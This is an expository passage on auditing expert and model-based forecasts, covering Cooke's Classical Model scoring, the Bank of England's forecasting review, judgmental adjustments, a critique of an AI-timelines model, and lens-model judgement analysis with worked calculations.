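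**The calibration score.** An expert's three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst finds the share sᵢ of the N true values that fell in each interval and compares it with the expected share pᵢ:

D = 2N Σᵢ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

D is 0 when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. If the expert's percentiles are right and the questions are independent, D approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability, under that distribution, that chance would produce a D at least as large as the expert's. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

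Suppose Iris, Tom and Ruth each answer 20 test questions. A perfect match would have 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values in the four intervals. Iris has 2, 8, 8 and 2, so

D = 40 × [2 × 0.10 ln(0.10/0.05) + 2 × 0.40 ln(0.40/0.45)] = 40 × (0.1386 − 0.0942) ≈ 1.78

Chance would produce a D this large about 62% of the time, so her calibration score is 0.62. Ruth has 5 true values in each interval:

D = 40 × [2 × 0.25 ln(0.25/0.05) + 2 × 0.25 ln(0.25/0.45)] = 40 × (0.8047 − 0.2939) ≈ 20.43

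Her score is about 0.00014. Ten of the 20 true values fell outside the ranges she had given a 90% chance of containing them, compared with four for Iris.

Iris's score is about 4,500 times Ruth's, which is a meaningful difference, but smaller differences may not be. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical ranges on ten questions and differed only in four of their medians. The expert whose four medians were exactly right scored 0.39, while the other scored 0.83. The first expert scored lower because the model counts a true value equal to the median as falling below it, which put too many true values in that expert's second interval. The chi-square curve is also a poor approximation with only ten questions. Hanea and Nane therefore treat any score above about 0.05 as good and advise against making much of differences between good scores.

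**The information score.** An expert could be well calibrated and still give ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also rewards concentrated forecasts. For each question, the analyst takes the range from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, stretches it to include the true value if it is known, and usually adds 10% at each end. The expert's probability is then spread evenly within each of the four intervals. If rᵢ is the share of the whole range that interval i takes up, the information score is

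I = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

averaged over the questions. On a range from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, while one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.1. The score doesn't simply measure the width of the range, since 15, 17 and 75 also scores about 1.1, because that expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the analyst can work with logarithms instead.

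**The cutoff and the weights.** Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the weight of an expert with calibration score C and information score I, before scaling the weights to add up to one, as

w = C × I if C ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

where α is the cutoff. With a cutoff in place, experts maximise their expected score in the long run only by giving the percentiles they really believe. Theory doesn't determine the value of α. The analyst tries each expert's calibration score as the cutoff, combines the experts who reach it, scores each combination on the test questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cutoff with the highest product of calibration and information.

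Suppose Tom's 20 true values fell 3, 7, 7 and 3, and the three experts had the information scores below.

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight without a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 80% |
| Tom | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 20% |
| Ruth | 0.00014 | 2.0 | 0.00028 | less than 0.1% |

Ruth's ranges are the most informative, but this hardly helps her because calibration scores vary much more than information scores. Suppose the best cutoff excludes only her. The client wants to know the chance that inflation will exceed 4% next year, and the three experts' distributions put it at 10%, 40% and 90%. The combined forecast is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. Equal weights for all three experts would give 47%.

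An outsider can check all of this with the percentiles, the true values and the analyst's settings. The settings include the cutoff, the 10% extension, the choice between ordinary and logarithmic scales, and whether each expert has one weight for all questions or a different weight for each. The file must also keep the experts with zero weight, because their answers help to set the ranges. In a panel on ice sheets and sea level that Hanea and Nane describe, only two experts had any weight, but removing one of the others reduced the combined forecast's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

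The file may also differ slightly from what the experts said. If an expert gives 0% as the 5th percentile of a percentage, there are no possible values below it to which the model can assign the lowest 5% of probability, so analysts usually add a tiny amount, such as 10⁻⁸, to the expert's value.

### What people have done with the Delft data

In 2008, Cooke and his colleague Louis Goossens released the data from Classical Model studies up to 2006, and Cooke's website now also has data from later studies. Hanea and Nane looked for the 79 professional studies with published scores, found 74, and reproduced their scores. They say they "re-run" the studies, but this report calls that recomputation because nobody questioned the experts again. The result is much better than in the seasonal forecasting case, where neither team could match the published figures.

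The files also show that 73% of the 322 experts in the older studies had calibration scores below 0.05. Combined forecasts were much better calibrated. Hanea and Nane scored three for each of the 74 studies, one with equal weights and two with performance weights, and only 6.7% of these fell below 0.05.

Even "equal weights" can mean two calculations. Suppose two experts estimate a percentage, one giving 5, 15 and 25 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles and the other giving 40, 50 and 60. Averaging their percentiles gives 22.5, 32.5 and 42.5, and so a 90% chance that the value is between 22.5 and 42.5. Averaging their distributions, as the Classical Model does, gives that interval only about a 13% chance, because neither expert thought it likely. Cooke tested averaging percentiles, which he calls harmonic weighting, on 33 studies, and in 18 of them its calibration score was below 0.05. To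 make outside checks easier, he left out experts who had skipped any test question, and he notes that his figures therefore differ slightly from the published ones.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Performance weights have an unfair advantage if the analyst scores them on the same questions used to set them. Hanea and Nane scored both performance-weighted and equal-weighted combinations this way in the 63 Delft studies with at least ten test questions. They found the performance-weighted combination clearly better calibrated in 51% of the studies and the equal-weighted one in 8%, with no clear difference in the rest.

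Cross-validation removes this advantage by setting the weights on some test questions and scoring the result on the others. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, did this for 49 studies since 2006, with 516 experts. They used about 80% of the questions to set the weights. For a study with ten test questions, they set the weights on each of the 45 possible sets of eight, scored each result on the remaining two questions, and averaged the scores.

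Performance weights had the higher product of calibration and information in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur less than one time in a million. Equal weights did better on calibration alone, though, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights won overall because their forecasts were narrower and more informative. A client who cares mainly about well-calibrated ranges could choose equal weights based on the same results.

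Weights set from so few questions are also unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 test questions. When weights were set using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight had a weight of zero with some sets and one with others. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method in general but can't validate a particular panel's weights.

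The researchers also tested whether the differences between experts could be due to luck alone. If they were, it wouldn't matter who gave which answer. So for each study, they created 1,000 panels of artificial experts by shuffling the answers to each test question among the panel's members. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels. By luck alone, one would expect two or three such studies. Some experts do seem to be better than others at judging their own uncertainty, at least on the test questions.

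This result doesn't refute equal weighting, although Cooke and colleagues argue that it does, on the grounds that anyone who uses equal weights must believe that the differences are random. Someone can accept that Iris is better than Ruth and still prefer equal weights, because ten questions may be too few to tell how much better she is. The instability of the ice-sheet weights is a good reason for this worry.

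Other critics doubt the data. Bolger and Rowe argue in *There Is Data, and Then There Is Data* (2015) that only experiments can settle whether unequal weights are useful. Most of the evidence also comes from people who use the model, including its inventor. Still, critics can use the published files to run their own comparison on the same panels, which they could not do with a panel that had reached its forecast by discussion.

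### The World Health Organization study

The method's largest test under difficult conditions was a World Health Organization (WHO) study of how much disease comes from food rather than from water, animals or other people. According to a companion paper by Hald, Aspinall and colleagues, *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, the study covered 18 infectious diseases and lead poisoning in 14 regions of the world. The organisers found experts through international networks and then through those experts' own contacts.

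*Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) examined the validity of results from 72 experts, who formed 134 overlapping panels and worked in five languages. The interviewers and experts were all new to the method. The experts could not meet as a group or be interviewed in person, so they answered the test questions online and returned their other answers on spreadsheets.

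Only four of the 72 experts (about 6%) had calibration scores above 0.05, compared with 29% in earlier studies. Combining the experts' forecasts with equal weights raised calibration to an acceptable level but made the forecasts vague, with an average information score of about 0.5 compared with 1.56 for individual experts. Weighting experts by performance raised the information score to 1.14 but reduced calibration somewhat. Performance weights had a better combined score for calibration and information than equal weights in 69% of the 112 panels with distinct membership, compared with 97% of the 33 earlier studies. Aspinall and colleagues attribute the drop to the compromises they had to make.

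This is encouraging for a difficult study, but it is limited evidence of validity. The researchers scored the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, because cross-validation wasn't practical. The panels shared so many members that they can't count as 112 separate experiments. Nobody yet knows the true values for the questions WHO wanted answered. Aspinall and colleagues raise the question of reproducibility at the start of their paper, but they didn't test it by giving the questions to the same experts again or to new, comparable panels.

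The researchers did publish the scores in a spreadsheet. The paper describes the scores as anonymous, but the caption for the file says that it contains the experts' names. In most Classical Model studies, the published report lists the experts without showing who gave which answer, and the client keeps that information for reviewers.

### How an expert reached a percentile

Suppose Iris gives 5% as her 95th percentile for next year's inflation. She might have remembered the worst year of the past decade, run a model, or started from her median and gone up until the number felt safe. The Classical Model gives her the same score in each case, because it uses only her percentiles and the true values.

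Aspinall and colleagues say that face-to-face interviews are preferable for capturing experts' reasons, but they had neither the time nor the budget for them in their own study. They asked experts for their immediate judgements, using spreadsheets to collect many thousands of numbers.

Even in a SSHAC study, where experts must justify everything in writing, their justifications don't determine the exact numbers. An expert who gives one model of a fault a weight of 0.6 must describe the evidence for it, but the same evidence could support 0.5 or 0.7. Experts also can't record influences they are unaware of. NRC warns them about anchoring, in which an early figure keeps later estimates close to it, usually unintentionally. None of these protocols requires a rerun to check whether Iris gives 5% again, or a counterfactual test of her reasons.

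## Forecasts that combine a model with judgement

The part of a forecast that comes from a computer model is often easy for an outsider to reproduce because, unlike an expert panel, the model always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Most official economic forecasts start with a model, and so do many companies' sales forecasts. People then change the model's answer by hand because they know something the model leaves out or no longer trust part of it. Outsiders have more difficulty finding out what was changed and why.

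### Splitting an error into its parts

Forecasters who combine a model with judgement usually collect the latest data, choose *conditioning assumptions*, run the model, and then adjust its output by hand. Conditioning assumptions are future paths for things the model doesn't predict, such as energy prices or tax rates. The resulting forecast describes what will happen if these assumptions hold, and the forecasters may not believe that they will.

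Suppose two forecasters each predict inflation of 3% next year, and it turns out to be 5%. Both saved the model's output and their own adjustment. Afterwards, each reruns the old model on the old data, replacing only the assumed energy prices with the actual ones.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer with assumed energy prices | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Manual adjustment | +0.6 | −0.4 |
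| Published forecast | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Model's answer with actual energy prices | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Actual inflation | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Error due to the energy assumption | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Error due to the adjustment | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Error due to the model and everything else | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Total error | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Most of A's error came from energy prices. A's adjustment went in the right direction and reduced the error by 0.6 points. The remaining 1.1 points are the gap between actual inflation and what the model would have forecast with the right energy prices, so they include both faults in the model and surprises unrelated to energy. Energy prices caused little of B's error, but B's model was worse and B's adjustment went in the wrong direction. If only the published 3% had been kept, nobody could tell the two forecasts apart. They would get the same score, and neither forecaster could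 learn from it what to fix.

The split also depends on why A made the adjustment. If A added 0.6 because the assumed energy prices looked too low, the adjustment was part of the energy forecast. Energy then explains 0.9 points of the error instead of 1.5, and A's judgement about everything else contributed nothing. The saved numbers are the same whatever A's reason, so an outsider would need a note of it to split the error correctly.

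### Inside the Bank of England

In 2023, after inflation had risen far above its forecasts, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting process. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) gives an unusually full account of that process, based on some 60 interviews and three weeks at the Bank.

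The Bank of England's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee sets UK interest rates and publishes a three-year economic forecast every quarter. Staff start work five or six weeks ahead by updating the previous forecast. They set the figures for the current quarter and the next using incoming data, short-term statistical models and their own judgement. COMPASS, a model of the whole economy, is officially the core of the forecast for later quarters, but by the time of the review staff had stopped using it to predict the effects of interest rates. They mainly used it to combine the results of other models with people's judgements and keep the totals consistent. The first row of the table, "model's answer", would be hard to fill in for the Bank, because the answer came from a chain of models and people added judgement at several points.

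The conditioning assumptions are easier to find, since the Bank publishes them. Interest rates follow the path that financial markets expect, taxes and spending follow announced government policy, and energy prices follow the futures markets. These conventions can produce a forecast that the committee doesn't believe, and anyone who rescores such a forecast is partly scoring the conventions. In November 2022 the Bank forecast a long recession, in large part because markets expected higher interest rates than the committee probably did. The Governor told reporters that the Bank's view of the right rate was closer to its alternative forecast, which held rates constant and showed a much shallower recession. In February 2021 the Bank assumed that the government's furlough scheme, which paid the wages of idle workers, would end on schedule, although most people expected an extension. The government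 soon announced one, and unemployment was lower than forecast.

The manual adjustments are the hardest part to recover. Committee members had concluded, for example, that inflation was feeding into wages more strongly and for longer than the models allowed, so they changed the forecasts of both. According to Bernanke, staff record these judgements, and each round's are typically added to those of earlier rounds. To remove the judgement from one forecast, an outsider would need to know what the committee added that quarter and what was left over from previous ones. The Bank releases transcripts of the committee's policy meetings after eight years. The first batch, from 2015, came out in January 2024 and included internal staff reports on forecast errors, more detailed than the summaries in the Bank's quarterly Monetary Policy Report. On that schedule, the 2022 transcripts will come out around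 the start of 2031.

### What Bernanke found and recommended

Bernanke considered the forecasting tools the Bank's most serious problem. Important software was out of date. Staff often had to move results from one model to the next by hand, and adding judgements was complicated. Years of makeshift repairs had left the system so awkward that staff had trouble producing alternative forecasts or learning from past errors. Even insiders with complete records would therefore have struggled to do what A and B did in the example.

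He also criticised what he called incrementalism, the habit of starting each forecast from the last one and making small changes. This is sensible most of the time, but it can delay forecasters in noticing that something basic has changed. Ad hoc judgements can hide the same problem. If a model predicts wage growth half a point too low every quarter, and the committee adds half a point every quarter, the published forecast looks fine and nobody repairs the model. When the economy changes and half a point is no longer enough, the forecast fails because of a flaw in the model that the forecast's good record had hidden.

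Two of his twelve recommendations concern tracing errors. In Recommendation 5, he asks staff to identify large errors and their sources, particularly errors that don't come from surprises in the conditioning assumptions. He also asks them to examine any variable whose forecast consistently depends on judgement from outside the models, and to meet the committee routinely to discuss whether a model or a judgement needs to change. In Recommendation 7, he asks for regular scenarios, which are forecasts made under different assumptions. One of their uses is to divide past errors among judgements, conditioning assumptions and other factors. For example, staff could take an old forecast and remove a particular judgement, or replace the assumed energy prices with the actual ones.

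These weaknesses were barely visible in the Bank's accuracy. Between the spring of 2021 and the autumn of 2023, its typical error (the root mean squared error) for inflation a year ahead was 4.60 percentage points, against 4.67 for the average of outside forecasters. From 2015 to 2023 the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.97. This suggests the same surprises hit everyone, though forecasters using similar models could also have made the same mistake.

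### The critics

In *The Bernanke Review*, Aikman and Barwell collected responses from economists who follow the Bank, many of them former staff or committee members. Several called Bernanke's review a missed opportunity. David Hendry and John Muellbauer asked what the Bank had been doing to need such basic advice on data and models.

Some of the objections concern what an outsider can check. Bernanke wanted the Bank to abolish its fan charts, which show bands of probability around each forecast, and make more use of scenarios. Aikman pointed out that anyone can test fan charts over a long period by counting how often the outcome falls inside each band. He saw no clear way to hold the committee to account for its scenarios. A scenario describes what would happen if, for example, gas prices doubled, and it can't be scored if they don't double. Charles Goodhart thought the choice of scenarios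 would be even more ad hoc than the fan charts. Bernanke had already answered some of this in the review, where he argued that the charts had weak conceptual foundations and that the Bank should publish its record of past errors instead.

Peter Westaway pointed out that share prices and exchange rates already reflect the interest rates that markets expect, so a scenario with a different path for interest rates should also start from different asset prices. The same problem arises when someone breaks down a forecast error by changing one assumption at a time, because in reality several of them would have moved together. If the committee won't disclose the interest rates it expects, Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, prefers that they be predicted by the model rather than taken from markets. That would also leave an outsider with one fewer assumption to disentangle.

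Several contributors wanted the staff to be responsible for the forecast, as they are at some other central banks. The contributors mainly hoped for better discussions and clearer communication, but auditors could also compare the staff forecast on file with a separate one from the committee to see what the committee had changed.

In *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) argue that the review did not address other crucial problems. They attribute some of the errors to unpredictable shocks, but say the Bank was also slow to react. Its forecasts of the next quarter kept missing in the same direction by growing amounts, and they show that a forecaster could have used this pattern to estimate how the trend had changed. An outsider can see such a pattern from the published forecasts and outcomes alone, but would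 need the Bank's private records to find out why it reacted slowly and whether the habit of small changes was to blame.

### What the Bank has changed

On the day the review came out, the Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all twelve recommendations and conceded that it had struggled to balance models and judgement in its central forecast. In 2025 it changed that forecast from the committee's "best collective judgement" to a baseline that the staff propose and a majority of the committee considers reasonable. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report July 2026* (2026) sets out scenarios beside the central projection and has a section on the key assumptions and judgements in both.

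The most direct response to recommendation 5 is the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (January 2026), which breaks down an actual forecast error by cause. Inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight percentage points above the forecasts of mid-2021. The Bank's staff estimate that later rises in energy prices account for around half of the gap and other global factors for most of the rest. Interest rates rose further than the forecast had assumed, which offset part of the error. Taylor charts the breakdown in a June 2026 speech, *Central reservations*, and explains that one part of it comes from news about interest rates, the exchange rate, energy prices and fiscal policy. This is the calculation that A and B made, but with four assumptions instead of one.

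The same method explains less of the errors after 2022, when the Bank's forecasts of inflation and wage growth were repeatedly too low. External shocks can't fully account for these errors. The staff suggest that high inflation fed into wages, and that firms and workers may have changed how they set prices and pay. In the table, these errors would fall in the row for the model and everything else, along with any faulty judgements.

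Outsiders can now do some of this work themselves, because the Bank has released its evaluation code and a large set of past forecasts with their data vintages. Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from forecast errors*, describe the software, which tests whether the forecasts were accurate, whether they were biased, and whether they made good use of the available information. The package doesn't include the more specific economic analyses, so it isn't enough to check the estimate that energy explains half of the peak error.

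Judgement is also still hard to isolate. The staff ran COMPASS without manual adjustments, using the data and assumptions available for each forecast from 2015 to 2025. Its typical error for wage growth a year ahead was 1.9 times the Bank's. For inflation it did about as well as the Bank a year ahead and slightly better at two and three years. The published forecasts also drew on many other models, so these differences can't be attributed to judgement alone. Abiry and colleagues say only that the comparison can reveal the combined role of judgement and everything else outside COMPASS. The model's design also benefited from hindsight, since the staff used the latest version of COMPASS, which treats energy in more detail because of what happened in 2022.

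### Companies that save both numbers

Companies are an easier case, because their forecasting software often saves its own forecast of a product's sales beside the version that planners have changed. For *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of them, the planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that the planners were too optimistic.

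All of this comes from three columns: the software's forecast, the final forecast and the sales. They show whether an adjustment helped, and the pattern is clear across thousands of adjustments, but they don't show why the planner made each one. Planners may make large changes when they have real news, such as a promotion or a lost customer, and small ones because they want to do something. Testing that explanation would require a log of their reasons. The columns may also miss some judgement. If a planner changes the software's settings until its forecast looks right, that adjustment is recorded as part of the software's forecast.

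The software's forecasts can also be hard to reproduce. When Boylan and his colleagues tried to repeat a published method for seasonal data, they found that the original paper had left out several settings. The M4 competition of 2018, which compared 61 forecasting methods on 100,000 data series, required entrants who wanted a prize to supply their code and instructions for reproducing their forecasts, so that the organisers could compare the results with the original entries. Some methods start from random numbers and can give slightly different forecasts each time unless the entrant also saves the starting point.

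### A public model of AI timelines

Sharing a model's code helps less when people choose its most important inputs by judgement. The AI Futures Project, a small American research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when AI systems will be able to take over all the programming at a leading AI company. It released its first timelines model with the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. One version of the model extrapolated a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete with a given reliability. The forecasters gave considerable weight to the possibility that each doubling of this length would take 10% less time than the one before.

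In June 2025 a critic who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* after going through the code. One objection was that this curve is hardly affected by its starting point. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

months, which is never more than 10T. With a first doubling of five months, ten doublings take about 33 months and twenty take about 44. An AI that started with tasks a thousand times shorter would therefore reach the goal only 11 months later. At a steady five months per doubling, it would be 50 months later. Titotal also argued that the record of past systems gave little support for choosing this curve over simpler ones.

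Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, replied the same month. He accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but defended the accelerating curve, arguing that an AI that can do month-long tasks may need few new skills to do year-long ones. He also said that the group's forecasts had never relied on the model alone. Because the code was public, titotal found real faults that no one could have found by reading the forecast. But examining the code couldn't settle whether progress will accelerate, and if the final forecast includes judgement from outside the model, recomputing the model's output, even perfectly, doesn't reproduce the forecast.

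The group released a new model in December 2025, with an online version whose settings anyone can change. In the group's April 2026 update, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's whole programming staff, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the change came from new data, and part came from his decision to cut the length of task that such an AI must be able to handle from three years to one.

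With both sets of inputs, an outsider could separate these two causes by running the model four times, using the old and new data with each of the two task lengths. By a rough calculation, the task length has to double about 1.6 times to go from one year to three. If it doubles every four months, the lower requirement brings the date forward by about six months, out of a total change of roughly a year and a half. If it doubles every six months, the date moves by more than nine months. The share due to Kokotajlo's decision therefore depends on whether the outsider changes the data or the requirement first, and a fair report would give both answers.

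Anyone can repeat those runs, but the settings depend on the forecaster's judgement. Lifland has given later dates than Kokotajlo using the same equations, because he chose different values. METR's tests can measure how long a task today's systems can complete, but they can't show whether a company could dismiss its programmers once an AI handles one-year tasks or would have to wait until it handles three-year ones. Kokotajlo can write down why he now thinks one year is enough, but for this setting he enters only the number 1 in the model.

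## Rebuilding a human forecaster as a formula

Kokotajlo's equations are public, though he chose some of the settings by judgement. Most people who forecast by judgement never write down an equation, but an outsider can try to work one out from their answers. Psychologists call this method *judgement analysis*.

### Fitting the formula

Suppose an outsider wants to predict Iris's forecasts. The outsider writes 100 short descriptions of economies, each with the same three figures, or *cues*: inflation, wage growth and unemployment. For each economy, Iris gives the chance that the central bank will raise its interest rate at the next meeting. A linear regression then finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to her answers. The result might be

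p = 10 + 12 × inflation + 5 × wage growth − 4 × unemployment

with everything in per cent. For an economy with 3% inflation, 4% wage growth and 5% unemployment, the formula gives 10 + 36 + 20 − 20 = 46%. The outsider then applies it to economies that Iris hasn't judged yet and compares its predictions with her answers. This second step matters because a regression can match old answers partly by accident, especially with many cues and few cases.

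The outsider doesn't need to know whether any bank raised its rate, because the formula is fitted to Iris's forecasts rather than to what the banks did. The formula can still predict rate rises more accurately than she does.

### Goldberg's clinicians

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this on 29 clinical psychologists. Each rated the same 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, using only 11 scores from the MMPI, a standard personality questionnaire. All the patients already had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses, and then checked whether the psychologist's ratings or the formula's agreed better with the diagnoses.

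To explain the results, he used the *lens model* of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. The name comes from the position of the cues, which lie between the person and the outcome as a lens lies between the eye and an object. The analyst runs two regressions on the same cues, one to predict the judgements and one to predict the outcomes. The lens model equation then breaks down the person's accuracy:

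rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Every symbol except the square root is a correlation. The right-hand column has the averages for Goldberg's psychologists.

| Symbol | Correlation between | Average |
|---|---|---|
| rₐ | the person's judgements and the outcomes | 0.28 |
| G | the predictions of the two regressions | 0.68 |
| Rₑ | the outcomes and the regression that predicts them | 0.46 |
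| Rₛ | the judgements and the regression that predicts them | 0.77 |
| C | what the two regressions leave unexplained | 0.08 |

Each regression splits its target into a part that a weighted sum of the cues can predict and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the cues. Judgements and outcomes can therefore agree only through their predictable parts, which the first term of the equation covers, or through their remainders, which the second term covers. With Goldberg's averages, the first term is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.241 and the second is 0.08 × 0.888 × 0.638 = 0.045. Their sum is 0.286, which matches the observed 0.28 apart from rounding and averaging.

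When the formula replaces the typical psychologist, Rₛ becomes 1 because the formula's forecasts correlate perfectly with themselves. The first term rises to 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.313 and the second falls to zero. Applying the psychologist's own weights without deviation adds 0.072, and leaving out whatever the psychologist got right by other means subtracts 0.045. The formula is therefore slightly more accurate than the psychologist, at 0.31 against 0.28.

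Goldberg attributes the gain to human inconsistency. Someone who is tired, bored or distracted will rate the same profile differently on different days, and these random errors can only lower the ratings' correlation with the truth. The formula keeps the person's general approach and drops the random errors. It also keeps the person's consistent mistakes, so a psychologist who always misreads one of the scores will pass that misreading on to the formula.

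For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula was slightly more accurate than the person it came from. Overfitting doesn't explain this, because formulas fitted to only a tenth of the profiles were still more accurate on the other nine-tenths in 72% of comparisons. The formulas did better even though the clinicians believed that the task depended on complicated patterns among the scores, which a weighted sum can't represent.

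Among the 181 patients from one of the seven hospitals and clinics, however, the typical psychologist's ratings correlated at 0.20 with the diagnoses and the formula's at only 0.13. C was 0.19 there, so the psychologists were using something informative that a weighted sum of the scores left out. The average rating of all 29 psychologists was also more accurate than the formula fitted to it, at 0.35 against 0.33. Averaging so many people had already removed most of the random error, which left the formula little to improve. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues report in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging in forecasting tournaments also works almost entirely by reducing noise.

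### Five decades of lens model studies

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected results from 78 papers covering 259 judgement tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. On average, 19 people took part in each task and made 88 judgements each. These figures come from the 2007 working paper. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks, so its averages may differ slightly.

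People's judgements correlated with the outcomes at 0.55 on average, and the formulas fitted to those judgements would have reached 0.64. The means were 0.81 for G, 0.79 for Rₑ, 0.80 for Rₛ and 0.05 for C. People did much better than in Goldberg's study, largely because the outcomes were easier to predict from the cues. About four-fifths of the tasks took place in laboratories, where the experimenter often decides how the cues relate to the outcome.

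The figure of 0.64 comes from multiplying G by Rₑ. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that a proper test would apply each formula to new cases, as Goldberg did. Measurement error is another weakness. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* criticises earlier meta-analyses for correcting neither for this error nor for the detail lost when researchers reduce an outcome to two categories. The advantage of formulas over people is therefore better established than its exact size.

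It was also smaller when people started with more expertise. Experts had an average C of 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices, which suggests that the experts used information the researchers had left out or combined the cues in ways a weighted sum can't capture. An outsider who replaced an expert with a formula would lose this knowledge.

### The ceiling that noise imposes

Noise helps the formula beat the person at forecasting, but it also limits how well any formula can predict what the person will say.

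Write Iris's answer to a case as Y = T + e. T is the average answer she would give if she could judge the same case afresh many times, and e is the noise on one occasion. Suppose that the noise averages zero for every case, that it is unrelated from one occasion to the next, and that it is equally large on both. Her two answers to a case then have only T in common. Across many cases, they correlate at

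r = Var(T) / Var(Y)

where Var is the variance. Now take any function f of the inputs, however complicated. The noise is unrelated to the inputs, so f can correlate with Y only through T:

Corr(f, Y) = Corr(f, T) × √(Var(T) / Var(Y)) = Corr(f, T) × √r

No correlation exceeds 1, so Corr(f, Y) can't exceed √r. If Iris's repeated answers correlate at 0.64, no formula, neural network or person working from the inputs can produce forecasts that correlate above 0.80 with a single set of her answers.

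The ceiling is higher than 0.64 because her earlier answers contain noise and a perfect formula doesn't, so the formula would predict her next answer better than her last answer does. If her forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across cases, the formula's errors would still have a standard deviation of 12 points, since 36% of the variance is noise and 20 × √0.36 = 12. If an outsider's formula gives 60% and she says 70%, the difference could easily be noise.

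If these assumptions fail, the calculated ceiling can be wrong. It will be too high if Iris remembers her first answers and repeats them, because she will look more consistent than she is. If she changes her method between the two sessions, it will be too low for the answers from either one. The ceiling applies to large numbers of cases, and a formula can exceed it by luck in a small sample or by overfitting the cases used to build it. If the outsider averages several of her answers to each case, much of the noise cancels out. With four independent answers per case, the ceiling rises from 0.80 to about 0.94.

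Data in Hoffman's *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960) show why the ceiling is useful. Two people estimated the intelligence of 100 others from nine pieces of information, then repeated the estimates several days later.

| | Judge 15 | Judge 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between repeated judgements | 0.876 | 0.836 |
| Ceiling (square root of the row above) | 0.936 | 0.914 |
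| Correlation between judgements and a weighted sum | 0.948 | 0.829 |

Judge 15's weighted sum has reached the ceiling, so no other formula could do noticeably better. The small excess is probably sampling error. Judge 18's weighted sum falls short of the ceiling, and Hoffman calculates that it misses about 18% of the variance in the consistent part of the judgements. A more complicated formula might capture some of that. Without the repeated judgements, an outsider could have mistaken Judge 18's unexplained variation for noise. Similarly, a low Rₛ, which Karelaia and Hogarth call consistency, can mean either that a person is erratic or that the person is following a steady rule that the regression can't represent.

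### How consistent forecasters are

Measuring r requires people to judge the same cases twice, and few studies do this. *Reliability of actual and predicted judgments across time* describes a typical design, in which 33 undergraduates rated proposals for 50 hypothetical public utility plants and repeated the task two weeks later. The gap makes their first answers harder to remember but also gives them time to change their minds.

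Ashton (2000) reviewed such studies of experts, most of which were in medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources and business. Average consistency differed between these fields and according to whether a study measured consistency within one set of judgements or stability over time. He calls knowledge of the subject "quite meager".

The ceiling gives a rough way round this shortage. If a formula correlates with someone's judgements at Rₛ, their repeat correlation must be at least Rₛ², because the formula cannot exceed the ceiling. Goldberg's average of 0.77 therefore implies a repeat correlation of at least about 0.59 for his psychologists. The average of 0.80 in the meta-analysis implies at least 0.64. However, a quarter of its tasks had 25 or fewer judgements per person, and regressions on so few cases partly fit the noise. In both cases, the people could have been much more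 consistent than these minimums.

The best-known estimates for forecasts of world events come from Satopää and colleagues' model of bias, information and noise. They applied it to a tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of volunteers forecast hundreds of events. In the model, an event happens if a hidden total of all relevant signals, Z*, is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading, Z, of that total. Bias is the difference between the averages of Z and Z*, information is the covariance of Z and Z*, and noise is the rest of the variance of Z.

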